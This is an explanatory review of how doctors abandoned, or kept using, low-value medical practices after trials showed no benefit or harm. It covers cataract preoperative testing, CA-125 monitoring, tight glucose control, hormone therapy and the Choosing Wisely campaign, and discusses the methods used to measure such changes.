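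The interval is fairly narrow. At the average rate of about 33 events per 1,000 operations, it runs from four or five fewer events with testing to five more. Even at the favourable end, doctors would have to test about 220 patients to prevent one event, usually a treatable rise in blood pressure or an abnormal heart rhythm. The trials give little evidence about the worst outcomes, though. Only three patients died across all of them and 61 went to hospital, so a modest effect on deaths could have gone undetected.

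The results also apply only to the kind of patients who took part. *Routine testing before cataract surgery did not reduce medical adverse events*, a digest of the large trial, reports that the researchers excluded people who were under 50, were having general anaesthesia, had had a heart attack in the previous three months, or had had preoperative tests in the previous 28 days. The participants were 74 years old on average and came from the United States and Canada.

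The trial measured what tests add to a medical history and physical examination, so those matter too. Keay and colleagues warn that in poorer countries a history may reveal little, since few patients have ever seen a doctor or received a diagnosis. Routine tests might find more there. According to AHRQ, Schein and colleagues advised ordering the tests only when a patient would have needed them even without surgery.

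The *3rd Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Evaluation of the Brazilian Society of Cardiology* (Gualandro, Yu and colleagues, 2017) found only one randomised trial of routine preoperative testing outside cataract surgery. That trial enrolled mostly low-risk patients having minor operations and also found no difference in complications or deaths. The case for dropping routine tests before major surgery therefore rests on weaker evidence. The evidence for cataract surgery is stronger, but more than half of the 440,857 patients in one cohort cited by the guideline still had a preoperative test.

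### CA-125 after treatment for ovarian cancer

CA-125 is a protein that doctors measure in the blood of women with ovarian cancer. *Reducing Overtreatment in Gynecologic Oncology* (Temkin, Tanner and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 80% of women with advanced disease have a raised level at diagnosis. Most go into remission after their first treatment but later relapse, and the level usually starts to rise two to six months before scans or symptoms reveal the relapse. The test is fairly accurate. The review *CA125 and Ovarian Cancer* reports a sensitivity of 85.9% and a specificity of 91.3% for relapse, and that repeating the test when the level is raised cuts false positives to below 2%.

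Doctors measured CA-125 regularly after treatment so that they could restart chemotherapy early. Temkin and colleagues point out that this helps only if treating a relapse early works better than treating it late.

*Management of relapsed ovarian cancer* describes a European trial that tested that assumption. In the trial, 1,442 women had a CA-125 test every three months after finishing their first chemotherapy. When a woman's level rose past a set threshold, the researchers randomised her either to start treatment early or to wait until a scan or examination showed that the cancer had returned. They randomised 529 women, 265 to early treatment and 264 to delayed treatment.

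This design avoided most of the dilution that weakens trials of tests. Only women with a raised result entered the comparison, so treatment could differ for nearly all of them, and a few hundred patients could give a reasonably informative answer. The design also avoided lead-time bias, the illusion of longer survival that arises when a test only makes the diagnosis earlier. Women in the early group began their next chemotherapy 4.8 months sooner. Counting survival from the start of that chemotherapy would have made them appear to live nearly five months longer, even if early treatment had not changed when any of them died. The trial counted survival in both groups from the rise in CA-125.

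Median survival was 25.7 months with early treatment and 27.1 months with delayed treatment. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death in the two groups, was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.20). Quality of life first deteriorated after a median of 3.2 months in the early group and 5.8 months in the delayed group. Women treated early spent 7.2 months in good overall health, compared with 9.2 months for those who waited. Chemotherapy probably caused much of the difference in quality of life.

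CA-125 worked as an accurate test should, but acting on its results worsened women's quality of life without lengthening their lives. The survival result is less precise than the cataract result, however. If deaths occurred at a steady rate, the confidence interval would be consistent with a median survival of about 23 to 34 months with early treatment, compared with 27 with delay. A gain of several months is therefore possible, though the trial gave no sign of one. The evidence on quality of life is firmer, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to treat early.

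Temkin and colleagues list the main criticisms of the trial, which are that it enrolled women with a poor prognosis, that the choice of chemotherapy for relapse has since changed, and that few of the women had a second operation to remove the returning cancer. The first two apply to many cancer trials, and they raise doubts without giving a reason to think that early treatment would now help. The third is more serious because it suggests a different use for the test.

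### Could surgery restore the value of monitoring?

Starting chemotherapy earlier does not lengthen lives, but CA-125 monitoring still could if it reveals relapses while they are small and isolated enough for surgeons to remove completely. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2013) made this argument in *CA-125–indicated asymptomatic relapse confers survival benefit to ovarian cancer patients*, using the records of 410 women treated at one Texas cancer centre between 1984 and 2011.

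Of these women, 84 had a second operation. Surgeons left no more than a centimetre of tumour in 92.2% of those whose relapse was detected by CA-125 before they had symptoms, compared with 43.5% of those who already had symptoms. The women without symptoms also lived longer. Wang and colleagues cite another retrospective study in which the chance of complete removal fell by 3% for each week of delay after CA-125 first rose.

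Lead-time bias doesn't explain the longer survival, because Wang and colleagues measured survival from the original cancer diagnosis. Selection might explain it, because doctors decided who should have surgery, and women whose relapse caused no symptoms may have had slower-growing cancers that would have killed them later in any case. Some of the study's own results also fit the argument poorly. The CA-125 level was not associated with the size of the tumour or the success of surgery, and it rose before clinical relapse in 58% of the women who relapsed, by a median of only 31 days.

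Evidence for the surgery itself has since become stronger. *Management of Patients with Epithelial Ovarian Cancer* (Arcieri, Tius and colleagues, 2025) compared the guidelines of major international societies up to August 2025. All the societies accept a second operation as an option that may prolong survival if surgeons can remove all the cancer, but they generally advise against it for women whose cancer no longer responds to platinum-based chemotherapy.

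The guidelines still agree that a rise in CA-125 alone, without other evidence of relapse, should not normally prompt treatment. The US guidelines make monitoring optional and recommend discussing it with each patient, since regular tests reassure some women and make others anxious. Arcieri and colleagues say that the benefit of monitoring has yet to be defined now that better scans, second operations and newer drugs are available.

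Newer drugs may also have made the test less accurate. Arcieri and colleagues cite a trial of women taking olaparib, a drug that helps keep some ovarian cancers in remission, in which CA-125 results agreed poorly with scans on whether the disease was progressing.

Even if surgery prolongs the lives of some women with a relapse, monitoring may not. Some could have the same operation after a scan or a symptom revealed the cancer, so monitoring could help only women whose relapse would by then have become impossible to remove. Finding out how many there are would take a trial that randomised women to regular CA-125 tests, with prompt scans and surgery when the level rose, or to no routine tests.

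## How use changed after the evidence came in

The large trial of routine tests before cataract surgery appeared in 2000, and cancer specialists heard the results of the CA-125 trial in 2009. To find out what doctors did next, researchers rely mostly on insurance claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send to insurers. Each claim includes a date and codes for the service and diagnosis. Claims cover thousands of doctors who never took part in a trial. Where claims are unavailable, researchers use disease registries or hospitals' electronic records.

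### Following a practice through the records

The simplest method compares use of a practice before and after a trial. It misleads whenever use was already rising or falling. Interrupted time series analysis deals with this by fitting a line to monthly use before the trial, extending the line past the publication date, and checking whether actual use departs from it. In its common form, segmented regression, the equation is:

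use in month t = a + b × t + c × A + d × A × (t − T)

Here T is the month the trial was published, and A is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The trend before publication is b, the sudden jump at publication is c, and the change in the trend is d. If c and d are both zero, doctors' use continued on its earlier trend.

Anaemia drugs show why the earlier trend matters. Patients with chronic kidney disease often become anaemic, and doctors give them drugs that stimulate the bone marrow to make red blood cells. In October 2009 the TREAT trial showed that aiming for a high haemoglobin level with one of these drugs, darbepoetin, did not reduce deaths, heart problems or kidney failure, and raised the risk of stroke. In June 2011 the FDA strengthened its warning about the whole class. Vu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uptake of evidence by physicians*, used US insurance claims from 2007 onwards to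 track use of the drugs among patients who were not on dialysis. They left out the three months on either side of each event so that short-lived reactions would not distort the trends.

Among commercially insured patients, 12% were using darbepoetin in January 2007 and 8% in September 2009, just before the TREAT trial's results came out. Use was already falling by about 0.13 percentage points a month, probably because trials in 1998 and 2006 had raised doubts about safety. At that pace, it would have reached about 6% by early 2011 even without TREAT, so anyone who simply compared use before and after the trial would have wrongly attributed the whole fall to it.

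After Vu and colleagues allowed for the trend, TREAT had little visible effect on use of the drug it had tested. Use did not drop clearly at publication in any of the three insurance groups they studied, and it rose slightly in traditional Medicare. After the FDA's warning, it dropped at once in all three groups, by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Use of epoetin, an older drug that TREAT had not tested, was already declining and fell faster after the trial in all three groups.

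These results don't show whether doctors responded to the trial, the warning or something else. Payers also changed their rules for these drugs over the same years, and the equation's estimate of a trial's effect includes the effect of anything else that happened at about the same time. A comparison group that the news did not affect would help, but Vu and colleagues had none.

Claims also leave out why a doctor ordered a test. An electrocardiogram a week before cataract surgery may be routine, or the patient may have complained of chest pain. Researchers infer the reason from dates and codes. A loose rule for identifying useless tests includes some justified ones, and a strict rule misses some useless ones. Coding can also change. Kim and Fendrick (2025), in *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare*, warn that if Medicare stopped paying for head scans after a faint,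 doctors might record the same scans as following a fall. The count of low-value scans would then fall even if just as many patients had them.

### Tests before cataract surgery

Catherine Chen and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) analysed 2011 Medicare claims for 440,857 cataract patients, the cohort that the Brazilian guideline cites. In the month before the operation, 53% of the patients had at least one preoperative test. Guidelines had advised against such tests since 2002 (Clark, 2015, *Half of Cataract Surgery Patients Undergo Unnecessary Tests*).

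The 53% figure overstates how much testing the surgery prompted, because older patients often have blood tests anyway. Chen and colleagues therefore compared the month before surgery with the 11 months before that. Spending on tests was $4.8 million (42%) above the earlier monthly average, so only about 30% of the month's spending on tests was extra. Spending on office visits rose by more, $12.4 million (78%). Some of those visits were compulsory. Until late 2019, according to *Routine preoperative assessment for cataract surgery is a source of frustration*, Medicare required a medical history and physical examination within 30 days before an operation at an outpatient surgery centre.

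The differences between doctors are better evidence of needless testing. Thirty-six percent of the ophthalmologists ordered tests for more than three-quarters of their patients. A patient's chance of having a test depended mainly on which ophthalmologist managed the evaluation, and UCSF's *Unnecessary Preoperative Testing Still Done on Cataract Patients* (2015) attributes this more to the doctor's habits than to the patient's characteristics. In KFF Health News' *Cataract Surgery Fast And Safe, But Many On Medicare Get Costly Pre-Testing*, Chen says that the doctors who tested most did not have sicker or older patients, which suggests that illness does not explain the extra testing.

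A single year of claims can't show whether testing had declined since the trial. *How much money is wasted on tests prior to cataract surgery*, a journal digest in Eye News, says that the rate had not changed since the guidelines, but that comparison has to rely on older data. Referrals for a medical evaluation before the operation rose by more than 60% among Medicare patients between 1998 and 2006, according to *Hospitalization after Cataract Surgery in a Nationwide Managed-Care Population*. An evaluation is not a test, and patients in both groups of the trial had a physical examination, but every extra visit gives someone a chance to order tests.

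Testing was still common in a later count that used a stricter rule. Mudumbai, Pershing and colleagues (2021), in *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery*, used the electronic records of the Veterans Health Administration, the US health system for military veterans, which pays its doctors salaries. They counted a test only if it took place within 30 days before the operation and within 30 days after a visit to an eye clinic or a pre-surgery clinic, and they excluded tests done close to any other procedure. Patients had at least one low-value test before 33,424 (nearly half) of the 69,070 cataract operations in the year to September 2017.

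The slightly lower rate among veterans doesn't show an improvement on Medicare's 53%, because 96% of the veterans were men and the two groups of researchers counted different things. Mudumbai and colleagues also found that some of the 135 hospitals and clinics tested almost nobody before cataract surgery, while others tested nearly everybody. Patients with more illnesses were somewhat more likely to have tests, so a few of the orders may have been sensible, but illness can hardly explain a range that wide.

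Most of the veterans' tests were cheap, at an average of $29 each. Heart ultrasounds and cardiac stress tests made up less than 2% of the tests but about 40% of the $2.6 million total cost.

### CA-125 after its trial

Katharine Esselen and colleagues compared CA-125 use before and after the trial, using a registry of six leading US cancer centres to follow 1,241 women in remission from ovarian cancer. The share who had at least three CA-125 tests within a year was 86% in 2004–2009 and 91% in 2010–2012. The share who had more than one CT scan in a year changed little, from 81% to 78%. According to the National Cancer Institute's *CA-125 Testing, CT Scans Still Used for Ovarian Cancer Surveillance*, the findings were the same whether the researchers dated the trial's results from the 2009 conference or from publication in the *Lancet* in October 2010.

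The harm in the trial came from restarting chemotherapy early, so the timing of treatment matters as well as the number of tests. Esselen and colleagues measured that timing in the 511 women whose CA-125 level doubled. The median wait for chemotherapy was 2.8 months before the trial and 3.5 months after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. So doctors had not clearly changed how they acted on the test, although even before the trial they did not treat most women immediately.

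The guidelines made the CA-125 test optional, so doctors who kept using it were not defying them. Routine scans also continued, although the Society of Gynecologic Oncology discouraged them. Scans accounted for about $14.2 million of the estimated $16.2 million spent each year in the United States on the two kinds of monitoring. The study followed the women only to the end of 2012, so it would have missed a slower decline. Some hospitals still base their follow-up on CA-125. *Rethinking Epithelial Ovarian Cancer Surveillance Protocols* describes a cancer centre in Kochi, India, where a raised CA-125 level leads to an immediate CT scan even if the woman feels well.

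### Tight blood-sugar control in intensive care

Cataract tests and CA-125 monitoring might have persisted because they rarely do obvious damage. Tight control of blood sugar in intensive care is harder to explain this way because it appears to kill some patients. In 2001 a trial in Leuven, Belgium, reported fewer deaths among surgical patients when staff used insulin to hold blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dL. Professional bodies pushed units to adopt the practice early, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, although the Leuven team failed to repeat the result in medical patients. Quality programmes also included tight control in their "bundles" of practices promoted together, according to a post on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog. In 2009 a larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, found more deaths and more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar with tight control.

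In *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care*, Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015) applied interrupted time series analysis to 353,464 patients in 113 US units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of admissions had blood sugar in the tight range. That share then grew by a relative 1.7% or so each quarter, which would have brought it to about 28% by early 2009. The share did not change after NICE-SUGAR. The researchers concluded that doctors adopted the practice slowly and steadily, then did little or nothing to abandon it.

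Their measure was indirect, however, because they classified each patient by the most extreme blood-sugar reading on the first day, which does not show what target the staff had chosen. The 17.2% of patients who were in the tight range before Leuven were presumably there mostly by chance. Episodes of low blood sugar fell by 22% in relative terms immediately after NICE-SUGAR, which suggests that some staff did use less insulin. Some units also had little tight control to abandon, since *NICE SUGAR TRIAL* notes that some clinicians seldom used it. Even so, if most of the units that had adopted tight control had dropped it, the share of patients in the tight range should have moved back towards 17%.

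Inconvenience didn't end the practice either. The same blog post quotes the head of intensive care at UCSF, who said each blood-sugar measurement took a nurse seven minutes.

### Hormone therapy after the Women's Health Initiative

Doctors and patients gave up hormone therapy for the menopause far faster. More than a quarter of American women took oestrogen in the 1990s, alone or with a second hormone, progestin, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). Many hoped it would prevent heart disease and dementia as well as relieve hot flushes. In July 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, reported that pills combining the two hormones raised the risk of heart disease, stroke, blood clots and breast cancer.

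Prescriptions for hormone therapy fell month after month. *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004) found that prescriptions for Prempro, the leading combined pill, were 66% lower in the first half of 2003 than in the first half of 2002, and those for Premarin, which contains only oestrogen, were 33% lower. *Sources of information influencing the state-of-the-science gap in hormone replacement therapy usage* cites data from another prescription database, in which the monthly rate fell from 12.5% to 9.4% within three months. *Trends in menopausal hormone therapy use among postmenopausal women in South Korea* reports a similar pattern in Australia, Britain, Spain and Canada.

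The decline continued for most of a decade. Yang and Toriola (2024), in *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Use Among Postmenopausal Women*, used a national survey whose interviewers asked to see the medicine containers, which avoids the problems of insurance codes. Hormone therapy use among postmenopausal women fell from 29.5% in 2001–2002 to 16.2% in 2003–2004, 6.7% in 2009–2010 and 4.7% in 2017–2020.

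Researchers in Marin County, California, tracked use of the same treatment after two trials. HERS, published in 1998, found that combined hormone therapy did not prevent heart attacks overall in women who already had heart disease. *Recent trends in hormone therapy utilization and breast cancer incidence rates* reports that use of the combined pills was steady before HERS, fell by 14% between 1998 and 2001, and fell by 57% between 2002 and 2006–2007, after the second trial found harm. Comparing these two falls is more informative than comparing unrelated practices, because the drug and the place were the same. But the second trial also studied generally healthy women, who made up most of the users, and the FDA then added a boxed warning, its most serious kind. We can't tell how much of the larger fall was due to the finding of harm.

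The rapid fall in hormone use had a drawback, because women stopped both the use that the trial had discredited and one that it had hardly tested. *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* points out that the women in the trial were 63 years old on average, and most were more than ten years past the menopause. Many younger women take hormones to relieve symptoms, and hormones remain the most effective treatment for hot flushes. Yet Yang and Toriola found that use fell most steeply among women aged 52 to 64, from 38.5% in 2001–2002 to 4.5% in 2017–2020.

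US officials now argue that use fell too far. HHS (2025), the US health department, announced in November that the FDA would begin removing the boxed warnings from hormone therapy. When the FDA (2026) approved the first six new labels, it estimated that only about 2 million women aged 46 to 65 had received a prescription in 2020, out of some 41 million in roughly that age group. The case for using hormones to prevent disease has not recovered as much. In 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, still recommended against it.

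Prescribing has recovered quickly. *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause hormone therapy* (2026) describes an analysis of 103,488 patients in which the rate rose from 18 to 28 prescriptions per 1,000 patients by 2024, and reached 61 in the first quarter of 2026. In KIOS's *Why the 'mad scramble' to fill hormone therapy prescriptions for menopause* (2026), a manufacturer of oestrogen patches attributes a sharp rise in demand to the new labels. Crediting the labels with the whole increase would repeat the mistake made with the anaemia drugs, because Sarnak reports that prescribing was already climbing before the FDA acted.

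### Why some practices fell quickly

| Practice | What the trial found | What doctors could do instead | Who heard the news | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before cataract surgery | No effect on complications | Take a history and examine the patient | Mainly doctors | 53% of Medicare patients in 2011 |
| CA-125 monitoring | No longer survival, worse quality of life | Wait for symptoms or other signs | Mainly cancer specialists | No change by 2012 |
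| Tight blood-sugar control | More deaths | Aim for a higher level | Mainly intensive-care staff | No clear fall by 2012 |
| Hormone therapy | More heart disease, strokes, clots and breast cancer | Lower doses or vaginal products | The general public | Nearly halved in two years |
| High-dose anaemia drugs | No benefit, more strokes | Lower doses | Specialists, then all prescribers through an FDA warning | Steady fall that began before the trial |

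Evidence of harm seems to help reduce a practice's use, since neither of the practices that merely failed to lengthen or protect life declined in these studies. But it can't be sufficient, because staff largely kept to tight blood-sugar control, which had the worst result of the five.

The availability of a substitute explains even less. Units could abandon tight control by aiming for slightly higher blood sugar with the same insulin, and eye surgeons could stop ordering tests. Women with severe hot flushes had no equally effective alternative to hormone therapy, yet many stopped taking it. *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* found small increases in the use of vaginal products and low-dose Premarin, but these offset little of the fall.

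Publicity fits the pattern better, especially when the patient can act on it. A woman who read about the Women's Health Initiative could stop taking her pills the same day without asking anyone. A patient in intensive care has no say over an insulin protocol, and a patient awaiting cataract surgery usually has the blood test the clinic has arranged. Publicity can also increase use. Esselen told the National Cancer Institute that patients often ask for CA-125 tests after hearing about them from other women or reading about them online.

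This judgement rests on five cases that differ in many ways, and researchers measured each one differently. The FDA can also put a warning on a drug's label, whereas a doctor who orders a blood count sees no such label. Use of darbepoetin fell more clearly after the warning than after the trial.

### What the research on de-adoption leaves out

Larger collections of cases contain little about tests. The review of 109 publications by Niven and colleagues included 68 on treatments and only 27 on diagnosis. Its search ended in March 2014, before the studies of cataract testing in Medicare and of CA-125 came out. The team also excluded research on whether doctors were using a practice for the right patients, giving X-rays for low back pain as an example. That exclusion probably removed much of the research on tests, because a test with little value for some patients is often useful for others.

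The evidence in the review was also weak in design. Thirty of the publications were before-and-after or interrupted time series studies, and one was a randomised trial. Only 16 publications explained why doctors had adopted the practice, and 10 of those cited observational research such as case series. The review found 13 frameworks for ending low-value practices, but only two publications described using one in a clinic.

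Niven and colleagues concluded that active attempts to change practice were the most likely to succeed. The cases above are consistent with that, since publishing a trial was rarely enough. But active attempts may have targeted the practices that were easiest to stop, and the review can't rule that out because most of its studies were uncontrolled.

### What low-value care costs Medicare now

Kim and Fendrick estimated how much low-value care remained in 2018 to 2020. Using a 5% sample of traditional Medicare claims, they counted the use of 47 low-value services, including screening tests, scans and procedures. They used strict definitions, so a prostate cancer blood test in a man over 70 did not count if he had a family history of the disease or an earlier raised result. They estimated that across the whole programme, these services cost Medicare $3.6 billion a year and patients another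 $0.8 billion.

Five screening services accounted for 59% of the total, and the Preventive Services Task Force recommends against all five. The two most expensive were lung-function screening for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and urine tests for bacteria, both in people without symptoms. Medicare already has the legal power to stop paying for such services. The five most common low-value services were different, and four of them were scans for heel pain, headache, fainting and low back pain.

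The total is uncertain because Kim and Fendrick extended their results to all 65.7 million people in Medicare, although their sample covered only those aged 65 or over in the traditional programme. People in private Medicare plans may receive more or less of this care. The estimate also excludes the follow-up care that low-value tests lead to, and this larger omission lowers the total. An earlier study they cite found that every dollar spent on low-value prostate screening in private Medicare plans led to another $6 of related care.

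## Choosing Wisely and its measured effects

Published trials seldom changed what doctors ordered, so in 2012 the American medical profession launched Choosing Wisely. The campaign asked specialty societies, such as those of cardiologists, radiologists and surgeons, to publish lists of tests and treatments that their own members used too often. This let researchers test on a large scale whether doctors will give up low-value care when their colleagues advise it.

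### How the societies wrote their lists

The idea behind Choosing Wisely is older than the campaign. In 2009 the National Physicians Alliance, a doctors' organisation, began similar work with money from the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), according to AJMC's *Health Plan Recommends More Interventions for Tangible Results With Choosing Wisely*. Zadro, Farey and colleagues (2019), in *Do choosing wisely recommendations about low-value care target income-generating treatments*, also trace the idea to a 2010 article that proposed a "top five" list.

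The board's charitable arm, the ABIM Foundation, launched Choosing Wisely with Consumer Reports in April 2012. Nine societies representing 375,000 clinicians contributed the first 45 recommendations, according to the ABIM Foundation's *Choosing Wisely*. By 2023, more than 80 societies had contributed over 700.

A society usually listed five services at a time. As LaPointe reports in *Choosing Wisely Slow to Reduce Low-Value Care, Resource Use*, the foundation required that each service belong to the society's field, that doctors perform it regularly and at some cost, and that the recommendation rest on evidence. It left the rest to the societies. According to *Physician Perceptions of Choosing Wisely and Drivers of Overuse*, their representatives often chose the services without consulting many members.

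Doctors faced no penalty for ignoring the advice. Lown Institute's *What have we learned after ten years of “Choosing Wisely”?* summarises a 2022 *New England Journal* essay by Elizabeth Rourke, a primary care doctor in Boston. She argued that the organisers had wanted to avoid any suggestion of rationing, a damaging accusation during the political fight over President Obama's health reform. The campaign's public materials fit her account. They urged patients and doctors to choose care that is supported by evidence, doesn't repeat earlier tests, causes no harm and is truly necessary. Cost is not among these criteria, although it was one of the conditions for listing a service. Health Net Federal Services' *History of Choosing Wisely* also warns against using the recommendations to decide what insurance covers.

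Keeping the lists voluntary probably made it easier to recruit societies, but it left persuasion as the only way to change practice.

### The end of the American campaign and its successors

The US campaign ended in 2023, according to *American Family Physician and Choosing Wisely* from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), which now keeps its recommendations only as an archive. The ABIM Foundation stopped maintaining the lists and moved on to a project about trust between patients and the health system. It encouraged societies to continue on their own, and at least one has. PALTmed (2025), a society for clinicians who work in nursing homes, added five recommendations to its earlier 15. One advises against replacing urine cultures with molecular tests when diagnosing urinary infections.

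Other countries had copied the campaign by then. Zadro and colleagues collected 1,293 recommendations published by June 2018. The United States produced 535 of them, Canada 309, Italy 174 and Australia 172, and the rest came from Britain, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Japan. They also found campaigns, or mentions of them, in nine more countries, but no readily available recommendations. So the campaigns in the more than 30 countries the foundation says it has reached are at very different stages.

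South Korea's campaign began in 2016 and was still active in April 2026. 정 (2026) writes in the newspaper column *의료의 질을 높이는 ‘뺄셈’의 미학* that 35 specialty societies take part and that the national health insurer supports them. The societies advise against making every patient fast before a scan with contrast dye and against routine brain-wave recordings for simple headaches.

### Seven services in the insurance claims

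*Choosing Wisely in the real world* (Today's Hospitalist, 2016) describes an early evaluation that Alan Rosenberg and colleagues at the insurer Anthem published in 2015, using claims from about 25 million members. They chose seven services from the 2012 lists that they could identify in claims. For each quarter, they calculated the share of relevant patients who received the service, starting in 2010 or 2011 and ending in September 2013, about 18 months after the launch. The Incidental Economist reports the results.

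| Service that the lists advised against | Share of patients who received it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging for uncomplicated headache | 14.9% to 13.4% | Fell |
| Heart imaging without a history of heart disease | 10.8% to 9.7% | Fell |
| Prescription anti-inflammatory painkillers for people with high blood pressure, heart failure or kidney disease | 14.4% to 16.2% | Rose |
| Tests for human papillomavirus (HPV) in women under 30 | 4.8% to 6.0% | Rose |
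| Antibiotics for acute sinusitis | Almost 84% | Not significant |
| Chest X-ray before surgery after a normal history and examination | More than 90% | Not significant |
| Imaging for low back pain without warning signs | More than half | Not significant |

The two falls were each about 10% in relative terms, but only 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points in absolute terms. Rosenberg and colleagues conceded that such small changes might not matter clinically.

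We can't credit the campaign with even these falls. Rosenberg and colleagues analysed the trend across all the quarters with Poisson regression, a method for counts. In its simplest form the equation is:

log(patients who received the service in quarter t) = log(eligible patients in quarter t) + a + b × t

The sign of b shows whether the share of patients receiving the service rose or fell over the whole period. Unlike the segmented equation Vu and colleagues used for the anaemia drugs, this equation has no term for the date of the event, so b would still be negative if headache imaging had begun to fall in 2010 and continued at the same pace.

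The rise in HPV testing illustrates the opposite problem. Science-Based Medicine's *Choosing Wisely Changing Medical Practice Is Hard* quotes Rosenberg and colleagues, who noted that HPV tests were becoming more widely available in those years. If the campaign slowed that rise, the analysis could not have detected it. A control group would have helped with both problems, but the campaign addressed all American doctors at once, so no group was clearly unexposed. The closest substitute would have been a comparison with similar low-value services that no society had listed.

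Publishing the lists probably didn't cause a large fall in use within 18 months. Antibiotics for sinusitis, chest X-rays before surgery and back imaging were the three most common services, and their use hardly changed. If the lists had greatly reduced all three, something else would have had to push each of them up by about the same amount at the same time, which is unlikely.

Claims data also overstate how much of this care was useless. David Gorski, the cancer surgeon who wrote the Science-Based Medicine article, helped run a statewide programme to reduce unnecessary scans in women with early breast cancer. Its database often omitted the symptoms that justified a woman's scan, so staff had to read individual charts. These omissions affect the estimated level of low-value care more than its trend, unless doctors change how they record symptoms.

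Later figures for other patients show slow declines too. LaPointe cites a study in which imaging for low back pain fell by 4% in about two and a half years after the launch. The Lown Institute, which campaigns against overuse, cites another in which the share of Medicare patients receiving any low-value service fell by 2.7% between 2014 and 2018, to about a third. Vitamin D screening and annual heart screening became less common, but doctors prescribed more opioids for back pain and more antibiotics for colds. Low-value tests before cataract surgery were still common among veterans in 2017, five years after the campaign began.

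### How many doctors had heard of it

Carrie Colla and Alexander Mainor reported that 21% of American physicians surveyed by the ABIM Foundation had heard of Choosing Wisely in 2014 and 25% in 2017, a difference that chance could explain. Physicians for a National Health Program, which campaigns for public health insurance, reproduces their summary in *Choosing Wisely*.

These figures are much lower than other estimates, as Colla and Mainor acknowledged. Another survey that the foundation commissioned at about the same time found that 45% of primary care doctors and 33% of specialists knew of the campaign, according to *Choosing Wisely Campaign Builds Momentum* (2016). Before the second survey, Daniel Wolfson, the foundation's chief operating officer, guessed that awareness was about 50% in AJMC's *Daniel Wolfson on Physician Awareness of Choosing Wisely Campaign*. In *Celebrating 10 Years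 of Choosing Wisely* (2022), Wolfson wrote that awareness had grown steadily each year, but the 2014 and 2017 surveys provide little support for that claim.

Surveys of this kind probably overestimate awareness, because doctors who know about a campaign are more likely to answer questions about it. A Norwegian survey shows how much this could matter. Breivold, Rø and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the usefulness of Choosing Wisely among general practitioners in Norway*, found that 81% of general practitioners knew of Choosing Wisely, but only 18% of those they approached had replied. If none of the others had heard of it, the true figure would be about 15%. That is an extreme assumption, but 81% is almost certainly too high. A Swiss survey had a better response rate, 60%, and found that 62% of the general practitioners who replied knew of the country's own version, "Smarter Medicine",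 according to *How do Swiss general practitioners agree with and report adhering to a top-five list of unnecessary tests and treatments?*

Doctors who hadn't heard of the campaign may still have known the evidence. The Incidental Economist argued that none of the recommendations were news to doctors who followed the research, and that it would be hard to find a physician who didn't know antibiotics were overused for sinusitis. But Gorski cites a study of Canadian cancer specialists whose adherence to guidelines against routine scans in early breast cancer varied, even though most knew and agreed with them. The same researchers compared scanning before and after the Choosing Wisely recommendation and found no reduction.

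### What happened when hospitals acted on the lists

To put the recommendations into practice, some hospitals and health systems built programmes that showed doctors their own ordering figures, removed tests from standard order forms or added alerts to the computer system. Cliff, Avanceña and colleagues (2021) reviewed 131 articles on the campaign's effects, published up to June 2019. Active programmes produced the intended result 65% of the time, compared with 13% when the recommendations were only publicised. Programmes that combined several methods succeeded more often than those that used one (77% against 47%). The type of service made no difference to the success rate.

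The gap between 65% and 13% is too large to dismiss, but it probably exaggerates the benefit. Only 17% of the studies had a control group. Hospitals tend to start a programme when they notice that they order a lot of some test, and their ordering might have fallen back towards normal anyway. They also have less reason to write up a programme that failed. Neither bias should affect studies of the national campaign as much. The percentages are also only counts of successes, and don't show how far use fell.

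The foundation's favourite example is a project with 14 health systems, funded by a grant from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity. Wolfson reports that all 14 reduced antibiotic prescriptions for adults with respiratory infections, 12 of them by more than 20%. Each of those 12 falls is at least twice as large as either fall in the Anthem claims. But the example has the same weakness, because he gives no figures for health systems outside the project, where prescribing may also have fallen. Randomised trials of feedback and alerts provide a fairer test of such methods.

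Levinson and Leis, who both receive support from the Canadian campaign, describe its successes in *Improving healthcare value* (2022) as modest and typically confined to single sites and tests that are easy to give up. Choosing Wisely mostly used education, which they argue is necessary but rarely enough, because many causes of overuse have nothing to do with what doctors know. They want physicians to set the standard and policymakers to apply pressure to meet it.

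Choosing Wisely Canada also worked to reduce unnecessary blood transfusions, which made up nearly 30% of red-cell transfusions in the country. Seven national societies had already called for more restraint, and the campaign turned their recommendations into benchmarks that hospitals could measure themselves against. Accreditation Canada, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, gave participants credit towards their accreditation. By 2022 more than 220 hospitals had joined, accounting for 75% of red-cell transfusions, so hospitals will take part without compulsion. Levinson and Leis do not report how many unnecessary transfusions the programme prevented.

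### What the societies chose to list

Critics suspected that societies avoided listing services that earned their members money. Ganguli, Thakore and colleagues (2021) classified all 626 recommendations that American physician societies had published by March 2021 in *Longitudinal Content Analysis of the Characteristics and Expected Impact of Low-Value Services*. They judged that 402 of the services (64.2%) did not affect members' income. Another 33.4% earned members money and 2.4% cost them money, according to Healio's *Low-value services within Choosing Wisely often revenue neutral for recommending societies* (2022).

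Nearly half of the services (45.4%) cost less than $200, and that share rose by 1.2 percentage points a year. Cheap services can still matter. The tests before cataract surgery, for example, add up because so many patients have the operation. Ganguli and colleagues also judged that 62% of the listed services were likely to start a cascade of further care and that 44.7% had a high potential for direct harm, though they acknowledged that these classifications were subjective. They didn't measure how often doctors used each service, so their study can't show whether the societies picked the largest sources of waste.

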